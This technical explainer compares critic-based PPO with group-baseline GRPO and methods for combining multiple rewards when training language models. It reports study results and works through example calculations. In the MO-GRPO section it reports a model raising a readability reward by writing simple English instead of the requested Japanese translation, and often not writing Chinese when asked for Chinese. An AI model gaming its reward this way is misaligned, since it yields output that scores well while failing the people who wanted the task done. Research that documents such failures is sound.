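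This protection depends on how accurately the critic estimates the primary advantage. Suppose two equally likely tokens have true correctness advantages of 0.1 and −0.1, and weighted length advantages of −0.5 and 0.5. PAPO reduces both combined advantages to almost zero, so the length reward cannot override correctness. If the correctness head's prediction is 0.2 too high, the correctness advantages become −0.1 and −0.3. The first token then gets −0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6 and the second gets about −0.02, so training favours the second token even though it is less correct. In an ordinary sum at λ = 1, the head's error would lower both advantages equally, and its effect on the gradient would cancel on average. PAPO's rule is not linear, so an error in the baseline can bias the gradient even at λ = 1.

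*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* applies priorities to gradients instead. When the gradients for two rewards point in partly opposite directions, the method removes the part of the lower-priority gradient that opposes the higher-priority one.

An older approach treats safety as a limit. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* cites as earlier work, splits helpfulness and safety into a reward and a cost, and optimises them under a constraint. A common way to train under a constraint is to maximise R − νC, where C is the cost, and to adjust the weight ν as training proceeds:

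ν ← max( 0, ν + η(average cost − limit) ).

The weight rises while the policy exceeds the safety limit and falls once the policy is within it. The limit replaces a fixed weighting of the two aims, but it applies to the average cost across answers, so some answers can still be unsafe.

Separate estimates of reward and cost suit this kind of training because ν keeps changing. When it changes, the program only has to recombine the two predictions as V_R − νV_C, as with the format bonus whose weight rose during training. Both heads still have to be updated as the policy changes.

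### Moving the KL penalty out of the reward

Developers can also simplify the critic's task by removing a component, such as the KL penalty, from the reward it predicts. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) describes GRPO as adding the penalty to the policy's update as a separate term, and PPO can do the same. The critic then predicts only the reward model's score, so at γ = λ = 1 every token in an answer has the same target again.

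This changes what the penalty discourages. Write D(s) for the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token probabilities after text s. The gradient of the total expected divergence has two parts:

∇E[ Σₜ D(sₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ ∇D(sₜ) ] + E[ Σₜ ( D(sₜ₊₁) + … + D(s_T) ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

The sum of ∇D(sₜ) reduces the drift at each position while treating the text so far as fixed. The other part makes a token less likely if it leads to more drift later. A separate KL term usually includes only the first part, whereas a penalty inside the reward includes both.

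Suppose one token leads to 100 more tokens with an average divergence of 0.05 each, and an alternative leads to none. With β = 0.05 and the penalty inside the reward, the first token's return is lower by 0.25 on average. If the penalty is the usual separate term instead, the later drift doesn't affect the choice between them. The critic's task is then easier partly because the policy is no longer trained to account for these later penalties.

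The program must compute the separate divergence term over all possible next tokens or use an estimate whose gradient restrains the policy on average. Adding the sampled log-ratio, log π − log π₀, directly to the loss does not work. Its gradient is ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ), which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so it adds noise without restraining the policy on average.

### Leaving a reward out of the critic's target

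Another option is to keep a component in the policy's reward but omit it from the critic's target. With γ = λ = 1, the advantage is then the full return minus a prediction of part of it. That prediction depends only on the text before the token, so using it as a baseline keeps the plain policy gradient unbiased.

The cost is extra variance. Suppose the critic predicts all the other components exactly, and let μₒ(s) be the average weighted return from the omitted one. The average squared advantage is

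E[Â²] = E[ Var(G|s) ] + E[ μₒ(s)² ].

The first term is noise that even a perfect critic of the full reward would leave. The second comes from omitting the component.

For example, suppose an answer has a 50% chance of earning 1 for correctness, and a separate length penalty subtracts 1 from answers that are too long. Half of the unfinished answers have a 90% chance of the penalty and the rest have a 10% chance. If correctness and length are independent, the average squared advantage with a perfect critic is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. If the critic doesn't account for the penalty, this rises to 0.75. Subtracting the batch mean removes the average penalty of −0.5 and brings it down to 0.50. The remaining increase of 0.16 arises because the critic doesn't distinguish answers that are likely to be too long from those that aren't.

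Leaving a component out of the critic's target therefore makes most sense when the critic can hardly predict it from the unfinished text. In the three-component example, leaving out the safety penalty reduces the variance of the target from 3.5 to 1.25. This does no harm if the penalty is equally likely whatever the text so far, because normalisation removes its average. But if the text shows when an unsafe ending is likely, the policy has to learn from noisier advantages.

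When λ is below 1, leaving a reward out of the critic can also bias the advantage estimates. If the critic doesn't predict a penalty given at the last token, the penalty produces no residuals before that token, so at λ = 0.95 only 0.6% of it reaches a token 100 places earlier. Because advantages are additive across rewards, the program can correct this by computing GAE for the rewards the critic predicts and then adding the omitted reward's full return. Early tokens then receive the whole penalty, while the other rewards keep their lower λ.

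JustRL II, a 2026 recipe from the MiniCPM RL Team for small reasoning models, combines a critic with a penalty for excessive length. According to the summary in OpenBMB's *JustRL II base model*, the value head's constant b starts at the average success rate on the training problems. This would suit a critic that predicts only correctness, but the summary doesn't specify whether the critic's target excludes the length penalty.

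Length could instead have its own value estimate. *Length Value Model* (2026) treats each new token as a small cost and trains a model to predict the discounted total of the costs still to come. If each token costs c and n tokens remain, that total is

−c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

With γ below 1, the value for length can never fall below −c/(1 − γ), however long the answer. This keeps very long answers from dominating the loss, but it also makes each additional token matter less. At γ = 0.999, going from 1,000 to 2,000 remaining tokens adds about 232c to the total penalty, whereas going from 9,000 to 10,000 adds less than 0.1c. The paper suggests using such a model as a baseline for length in PPO, but its experiments study how to control length while a model writes.

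## Does removing the critic remove the problem of combined rewards?

Without a critic, no network has to learn to predict a sum of rewards. A program can instead sample several answers to the same prompt, add up each answer's rewards and compare the totals. GRPO, the most common method of this kind, also rescales the totals separately for each prompt, which causes a different problem when several rewards are combined.

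### From a group of answers to an advantage

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which computes advantages as follows.

1. The policy writes G answers to one prompt.
2. A reward model or a checking program gives each answer a total reward Rᵢ.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation: Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
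4. Every token in answer i receives the advantage Âᵢ, and the policy trains on it with PPO's clipped objective.

If four answers score 5, 3, 3 and 1, their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.63 (dividing by G − 1, as in all the examples here). The advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22.

The leave-one-out baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues tested for RLHF, compares each answer with the average of the others:

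Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1).

The same four answers then have advantages of 2.67, 0, 0 and −2.67. As Lambert explains, leaving out an answer's own reward makes the baseline independent of that answer, which keeps the gradient unbiased. Including it does little harm, however. Rearranging the formula gives

Âᵢ = G/(G − 1) × (Rᵢ − mean),

so subtracting the full group mean only makes every update smaller by the same factor.

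Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much each prompt counts. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate p, the gap between the advantages of a correct and a wrong answer becomes about 1/√(p(1 − p)). That is 2 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division for this reason.

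### What the group costs

A group baseline removes the need to store and train a critic, but the policy must generate several answers to each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question in batches of 1,024, so each batch covered only 16 questions. Smaller groups give noisier baselines. If the rewards for a prompt have variance σ², the leave-one-out advantage with G answers has variance σ²G/(G − 1), which is 2σ² with two answers, 1.33σ² with four and 1.07σ² with 16.

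A group in which all answers score the same gives no signal. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, every answer fails in 85% of groups of 16 and 53% of groups of 64.

Every token in an answer also gets the same advantage. In the Australian example, subtracting the mean of 4 gives the words "The capital is" an advantage of +1 in the Canberra answer and −1 in the Sydney answer. These updates cancel because both answers begin with the same words. But long answers soon diverge, and a good step in a failed answer gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that followed it. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step and giving each token the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. This distinguishes between steps, but it needs a reward model that can score them.

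### Different totals, identical advantages

Suppose an answer can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format, and the policy writes two answers, A and B. The table gives B's advantage, and A's is the negative of B's. The cases come from *GDPO*, which normalises each reward before adding them.

| A's rewards | B's rewards | Totals | GRPO | Mean subtracted only | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
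| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a group of two answers, A and B, GRPO gives B the same advantage whether it beats A on one reward or on both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of any difference. This happens even if there is only one reward. In larger groups, GRPO preserves the relative gaps between answers but still removes their overall spread.

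The total also doesn't show which rewards an answer earned. *GDPO* presents this as another drawback, using an example in which three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. GRPO's advantages are zero because the totals are equal. GDPO's are also zero, although the paper claims otherwise, because the normalised rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, which cancel when added.

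In other groups, GDPO can give different advantages to answers with equal totals. Suppose four answers earn (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives the first answer 0.63 and the next two 0.37, because only one answer earned the first reward. If the aim is to maximise the sum, those three answers are equally good and should get the same advantage, as they do under GRPO. So besides restoring lost information, GDPO gives more weight to rewards that few answers in the group earned.

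In the paper's count, GDPO can produce more distinct sets of advantages than the other methods. But having more distinct values does not necessarily make them more accurate.

### How well did GDPO work?

After adding the normalised rewards, GDPO divides all the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

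The best-replicated test trained models to call software tools, with five runs per method and four answers per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The results below are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
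| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The 0% is surprising, since leaving out the division keeps the difference between totals of 1 and 2. The division had probably been strengthening the effect of the format reward. When all four answers to a question are equally correct, they differ only in format, and GRPO scales that difference up to match those in other groups. Without the division, it stays small compared with the differences in groups where correctness varies by several points.

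In the mathematics experiments, each response earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. In that GRPO run, the correctness reward had begun to fall after about 400 steps. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mostly avoided a loss of accuracy while making the answers much shorter.

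A coding test added a third reward for programs that ran without errors. Pass rates were almost the same for both methods, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers broke the length limit less often. None of these experiments included PPO, so they compare ways of normalising rewards within a group and can't show whether a critic would have done better or worse.

### The reward that varies most has the most influence

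Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed normalising each reward separately four months before GDPO. They were concerned with balance. For a very large group, they show that the correlation between reward i and GRPO's advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ),

where σᵢ is that reward's standard deviation, σ is the total's, and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the others. If the rewards are independent, this is just σᵢ/σ. In the earlier example with three components, the correlations are 0.80 for safety, 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.27 for format. Normalising each reward first makes all three 0.58.

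This imbalance comes from summing the rewards, as in the dementia-care dialogues. GRPO's division doesn't cause it, because dividing the total by one number leaves the proportions of its components unchanged.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for readability. The readability reward varied more. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the starting model's.

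| Method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With GRPO, the model had learned to raise the readability score by writing simple English instead of Japanese. When the same model translated into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs with GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% with MO-GRPO and 14.7% before training.

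Two further tests suggest that GRPO's failure came mostly from the rewards. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language cut GRPO's non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. In the Japanese task, scaling each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured beforehand, also prevented the problem. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group, although fixed values that suit one set of texts may not suit another.

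Giving rewards equal influence can also stop a model from learning. In a test on general instructions, one reward favoured long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but developers who cared more about quality would not want it.

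### DVAO gives variable rewards more weight

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, draw the opposite conclusion about variance. They treat a reward that varies widely within a group as a strong signal and one that varies little as noise. DVAO normalises each reward, then weights it by its standard deviation:

Â = Σₖ wₖσₖÂₖ / Σₖ wₖσₖ.

Because Âₖ was formed by dividing by σₖ, the two cancel, which leaves

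Â = (R − mean of R) / Σₖ wₖσₖ,

where R is the weighted total. This is GRPO's advantage with a different divisor. The most variable reward still dominates, and in the two-answer example above, totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) still give the same pair of advantages.

DVAO does reduce the effect of conflicting rewards on the policy when the answers' totals are nearly equal. Suppose one answer earns rewards of 1 and 0, and another earns 0 and 0.9. Their totals are 1 and 0.9, but GRPO still gives them advantages of ±0.71. DVAO divides by the sum of the separate standard deviations, which is 19 times larger than the standard deviation of the total, so its advantages are ±0.04.

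Jiang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 16 answers per problem. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy, 4 billion parameters | Within the limit | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.78% | 90.41% | 33.31% | 94.28% |
| GRPO on the summed reward | 38.99% | 96.39% | 46.26% | 98.71% |
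| Each reward normalised, then added | 38.75% | 96.23% | 45.42% | 98.84% |
| GDPO | 13.41% | 97.81% | 14.69% | 99.99% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 99.91% | 47.49% | 99.92% |

DVAO was 3.2 and 1.2 points more accurate than GRPO and also led on both tool-use models. Jiang and colleagues report one trained model per setting, so chance may explain some of these gains.

GDPO's loss of 25 to 31 points is hard to explain. As described, GDPO differs from the method in the row above only in normalising advantages across the batch. The advantages already average zero, so this step multiplies them all by the same factor, which the Adam optimiser largely cancels. An unstable run or a difference in implementation is a more likely cause than the normalisation. The result at least shows that GDPO's success in its own paper doesn't transfer reliably.

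A reward may vary because the answers differ in quality or because the scoring is erratic, so we can't tell from its variance which approach is right. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that DVAO would amplify an erratic reward. Separate normalisation instead enlarges small differences that may be meaningless.

### Measuring the sum and choosing the weights

A critic has to predict the expected total reward from an unfinished answer, and its predictions may be poor. A group baseline uses totals already measured, but GRPO then divides by a different number for each prompt. The leave-one-out baseline avoids both problems. It only subtracts, so the advantage for a weighted sum of rewards is exactly the weighted sum of the separate advantages, and on average the gradient follows the composite reward the developers specified.

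The combined reward is noisy with or without a critic. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (Adams, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for GRPO in which more rewards slow convergence and larger groups speed it up. The bound is weak evidence that adding rewards slows convergence, because its derivation assumes that noise grows with the number of rewards.

Measuring the sum accurately also does not show that its weights are right, and changing the weights may not have the intended effect. *GDPO* describes runs with a 7-billion-parameter model that lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 and kept the weight on correctness at 1. The share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The paper's explanation is that the length reward is much easier to earn, so the policy still optimises for it at the lower weights.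 GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels the weight in any group whose answers differ only in the length reward, as with the small length penalties described earlier.

Changing the reward itself worked better. When answers earned the length reward only if they were also correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%. The share of its answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, with 29.2% of answers over the limit.

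## When is a critic worth its cost?

When PPO and GRPO use the same number of answers per update, PPO usually does better with small batches, and GRPO does about as well with large ones. A critic is therefore most useful when answers take a lot of compute to generate. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks with a single, automatically checked score.

Ahmadian and colleagues made an early case against critics in preference-based RLHF. They found that reward fell as the advantages relied more on the critic. They worked with short texts, which take little compute to sample in groups.

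The case for critics is strongest on long tasks. An agent in a computer terminal may issue dozens of commands before a program checks the result, so running 16 attempts at every task may take too much compute. A critic can also give more credit to the command that fixed the problem. Some researchers argue for using critics on such tasks, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues.

A comparison of PPO and GRPO can't hold samples, computation and memory equal all at once, because PPO uses more computation and memory for the same number of samples. A fair comparison has to report both samples and computation, tune both methods equally and change only the advantage computation.

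In timings from Li and colleagues, the critic took 189 of the 582 seconds in each step. Without it, the same time would allow about 50% more answers, so to be worth using, the critic has to help training more than a roughly 50% larger batch would. If generation takes 80% of the time without a critic and policy training takes the rest, adding a critic lengthens the step by only about a quarter, and the batch it has to beat is only about 25% larger.

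### Measuring the direction of an update

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. It also measured how closely the direction of each method's gradient matched that of the true policy gradient. Direction matters more than length because optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the gradient's length.

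Their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a batch of B answers, the expected cosine is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B).

The alignment c is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true gradient. Critic bias can lower it. The noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient from one answer, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The formula follows from treating a batch gradient as the average gradient plus noise. The noise averages to zero along the true direction, but it lengthens the batch gradient by a factor of about √(1 + ν/B), which lowers the cosine.

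A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the cosine above c. Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.9 and a noise scale of 1,000, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000.

| Answers per batch | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Setting the two expected cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

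B* = (c_P² ν_G − c_G² ν_P) / (c_G² − c_P²),

where P stands for PPO and G for GRPO. In the example, B* is about 11,800. If PPO relied less on the critic's predictions, its alignment might rise to 0.99 and its noise scale to 2,000, and B* would then be about 96,500.

Wei and colleagues tested the formula on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (a running robot). They estimated the true gradient from about two million trajectories, or complete attempts. They then measured c and ν at a batch size of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosine at smaller batch sizes, with a median error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for Pendulum.

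In HalfCheetah, from update 500 onwards, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, but it had a lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic lowered alignment without reducing noise, so GRPO is better at every batch size according to the formula.

Longer tasks also tend to have noisier gradients. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, because each term ∇log π averages zero given everything before it. Terms for different actions are therefore uncorrelated, and their average squared lengths add. When Wei and colleagues lengthened the tasks from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum.

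### Results at different batch sizes

Wei and colleagues then trained language models on two kinds of task. A 3-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems in up to 4,096 tokens, with three runs per setting. A 4-billion-parameter model worked in a terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, with one run per setting. Each mathematics answer received a training reward of 1 or 0, while hidden tests determined the reward for terminal tasks.

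For PPO, they used VAPO's rule for adjusting the policy's λ to the answer's length H, with a parameter α in place of VAPO's constant:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH).

With a smaller α, the advantage estimate relies more on the critic. For a 4,000-token answer, the three tested values of α (0.1, 0.5 and 1.5) give a λ of 0.9975, 0.9995 and 0.9998. The final score then has a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51, respectively, in the first token's advantage. The table shows average test scores, in per cent, over five mathematics benchmarks or two terminal benchmarks.

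| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
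| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

At small batch sizes, using a critic helped about as much as quadrupling the batch. In mathematics, PPO with α = 0.5 scored 43.0% with four answers per update, close to GRPO's 43.3% with 16. On terminal tasks, PPO with α = 1.5 scored 38.8% with 512 attempts, and GRPO needed 2,048 to score 38.9%. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO matched PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5, and in mathematics it beat PPO with α = 0.1.

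At the smallest batch size, part of GRPO's disadvantage probably came from its small groups. Each batch had two answers to each of two problems. With a 50% success rate, the scores within both pairs would match in a quarter of batches, and the policy would learn nothing from those batches.

The control tasks show a similar pattern. In Pendulum, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 at 4 trajectories per update when the task had 5 actions, at 256 when it had 25, and at 65,536 when it had 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 was still ahead of GRPO at 65,536. Setting λ to 1 gave almost the same scores as α = 1.5, so PPO can outperform GRPO even when it uses the critic only as a baseline.

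VAPO itself uses α = 0.05, which relies on the critic more than any setting in the table. It trained on batches of 512 answers, so its good results may not carry over to much larger batches.

### The full cost of the critic

PPO and GRPO used the same number of answers per update, but Wei and colleagues first trained PPO's critic on extra answers that GRPO never used. In mathematics, this pretraining took 3,200 answers, as many as a whole training run with four answers per update. On terminal tasks, it took 16,000 attempts, compared with 25,600 for a training run with 128 per update. If all the pretraining attempts are counted towards a single PPO run, the fourfold saving in terminal attempts falls to about 2.5-fold. However, several runs can share one pretrained critic, as they did here.

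PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 attempts per update took an estimated 91 GPU-hours, plus about 50 to train the critic beforehand. GRPO reached a similar score with 512 attempts per update and 342 GPU-hours, more than twice PPO's total. With 2,048 attempts, however, GRPO matched PPO's score with 18–29% less computation, even without counting the critic's earlier training. These figures are estimates for an efficient system and leave out the time processors sit idle, so actual training times could differ. The comparison also didn't equalise memory.

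PPO had other advantages. Its critic saw information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer in mathematics and the grading tests in terminal tasks. A check with α = 1.5 suggests this mattered little in mathematics, where removing the information changed the average test score by at most 0.3 points. Wei and colleagues report no such check for terminal tasks. They also tried several settings for the critic's learning rate and number of passes over the data, but took the policy's learning rate from earlier work.

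PPO's lead of 3 to 6 points on terminal tasks at 128 and 512 attempts comes from one training run per setting. Wei and colleagues estimated their error margins by evaluating each trained model repeatedly, which doesn't capture differences between training runs. The mathematics results, with three runs each, are more reliable but show smaller leads.

### JustRL II and T1

The MiniCPM RL Team reports a larger benefit from the critic in JustRL II. With a critic, a 2-billion-parameter model rose from about 61% to 81% on AIME 2025, while GRPO, which has no critic, levelled off at 74%. The team says both runs used the same data and compute.

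However, its description of the GRPO run mentions about 100,000 problems from public datasets, whereas OpenBMB's summary gives 32,412 cleaned problems for JustRL II. If the 74% comes from the uncleaned data, the cleaning could explain part of the gap. It removed problems that the starting model solved in all eight attempts. In the GRPO run, 55–70% of groups gave no signal because all eight answers had the same reward. Removing the easy problems would reduce that waste with or without a critic.

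JustRL II also changed how training handled very long answers, so the 7-point gap reflects the whole recipe, not just the critic. In the GRPO run, average answer length rose from about 30,000 tokens to between 45,000 and 50,000, and the share of answers cut off at the limit rose from about 1% to 6–8%. JustRL II still sampled eight answers per problem, so its critic required compute on top of what the group already used.

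Yang and colleagues trained T1 with a critic to avoid using groups, on tasks where a single batch took hundreds of hours of sandbox time. PPO raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, from 49.4% to 64.0%. This shows that PPO with a full-size critic can work on long tasks, but not that it beats GRPO, because the baseline is the model before reinforcement learning.

An earlier T1 training campaign never improved on its starting model. It had a critic with no warm-up, a reward only for fully solved tasks and a different set of tasks. The successful run changed all three, so its success can't be attributed to the critic's warm-up alone. In tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat.

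### Using the critic only when it helps

At each step, *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic if explained variance is above zero and the group's average reward otherwise.

The rule compares two sources of variance. Let U be the variance of the true values, E the variance of the critic's errors and N the noise from later sampling. At γ = λ = 1, the advantages have a variance of E + N with the critic and U + N with the average, so

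explained variance = (U − E) / (U + N).

Explained variance is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values. Suppose half of the unfinished answers to a prompt succeed 90% of the time and the rest 10%. The variance of the true values, U, is then 0.16, and the variance from chance in the final outcome, N, is 0.09. If the variance of the critic's errors, E, is 0.04, explained variance is 0.48 and the critic helps. If E is 0.2, explained variance is −0.16 and the prompt's average reward is the better baseline.

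However, explained variance is unaffected by a constant error in the critic's predictions. If the predictions for this prompt are all 0.5 too high but otherwise exact, EVPO still uses them. The average squared advantage is then 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the group average, unless the program also subtracts the mean advantage. Estimates of explained variance from small groups are also noisy, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge having no guarantee for small samples.

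EVPO was tested on two grid games (Sokoban and FrozenLake), a simulated shopping site and competition mathematics. The table gives each method's best success rate.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

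PPO clearly beat GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks, and the two were about equal on mathematics. Each score comes from 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. If those attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 2 points, so EVPO's lead on mathematics may be partly chance. Within each task, all methods used the same hyperparameters, which might have suited some methods better than others.

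Pan and colleagues also added random noise to the predictions of a fully trained critic on FrozenLake. The policy did worse as the noise increased and eventually collapsed. This is direct evidence that a bad critic can ruin training even when there is only one reward. EVPO limits that risk, but it needs as much memory as PPO because it trains the critic throughout.

### A critic trained more carefully

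Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tried to make the critic reliable enough to replace the group. Their method, BPCO, keeps the critic's predictions within the possible range of the reward:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min)(½ + arctan(z)/π),

where z is the value head's output. BPCO trains the critic on observed returns, adjusts the policy's λ to answer length and doesn't normalise advantages. It also clips each token's change in probability by a fixed amount instead of a fixed ratio.

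They developed the method on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve, so a sound method should solve nearly all of them. Ordinary PPO collapsed on these problems even with λ = 1, but changing only the clipping rule made training stable. Instability that seems to come from a bad critic may therefore have another cause. When they lowered λ to 0.99, training became unstable again, and keeping the critic's predictions between 0 and 1 helped stabilise it.

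In the larger tests, BPCO sampled one answer per prompt, while the group method sampled 16 answers to each of fewer prompts. Both used the new clipping rule and the same total number of answers. BPCO did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and about as well with the other. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison leaves out the critic's extra computation and memory. They also developed BPCO step by step on the small dataset and describe no similar tuning for the group method.

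The small test of BPCO updated the policy on 256 answers at a time. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, PPO with α = 0.5 still led GRPO by 0.8 points at that batch size. Those runs normalised PPO's advantages, which Qi and colleagues advise against, so a better PPO method might stay ahead of GRPO at larger batch sizes.

### From one checked score to composite rewards

BPCO's test on open-ended prompts is the closest of these experiments to RLHF. A 4-billion-parameter judge model scored each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. BPCO learned faster than the group method, which eventually caught up. Adding the criteria to the critic's input raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy. The judge gave one score within a known range, so the test doesn't cover a sum of separate reward models with different scales.

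In T1, each attempt earned 1/20 for every check it passed, so the reward was a sum. The critic's explained variance in the successful run settled between 0.71 and 0.86, so a single critic can predict a sum of many components well. But these components all had the same scale and weight. The number of checks also varied between tasks, with a median of 4 and a maximum of about 35, so the critic could have explained much of the variance by recognising which tasks had many checks.

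RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, but T1 and the language-model runs of Wei and colleagues did not use one. The penalty has no upper limit, and reward model scores often have none either, so using BPCO's bound on predictions would first require bounding the reward.

Under the formula for B*, a composite reward could favour either PPO or GRPO. In the earlier example, GRPO overtook PPO at about 11,800 answers. If extra reward components doubled both noise scales and left the alignments unchanged, B* would double to about 23,600. If they instead made the critic less accurate, lowering PPO's alignment from 0.9 to 0.8, B* would fall to about 4,300. None of these studies measured how adding reward components changes alignment or noise.

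Wei and colleagues also measured agreement with the gradient of the training reward, so a higher cosine does not help when a learned reward is flawed.

The effect of sampling compute on this choice should transfer more directly. In RLHF on short answers, generating a group takes little compute, which favours GRPO or the leave-one-out baseline. Long dialogues with simulated users take more, so a critic could save more. PPO did worse than GRPO on such dialogues in the dementia-care experiment of Song and colleagues, but their PPO lacked a separate, pretrained critic, which could still help.
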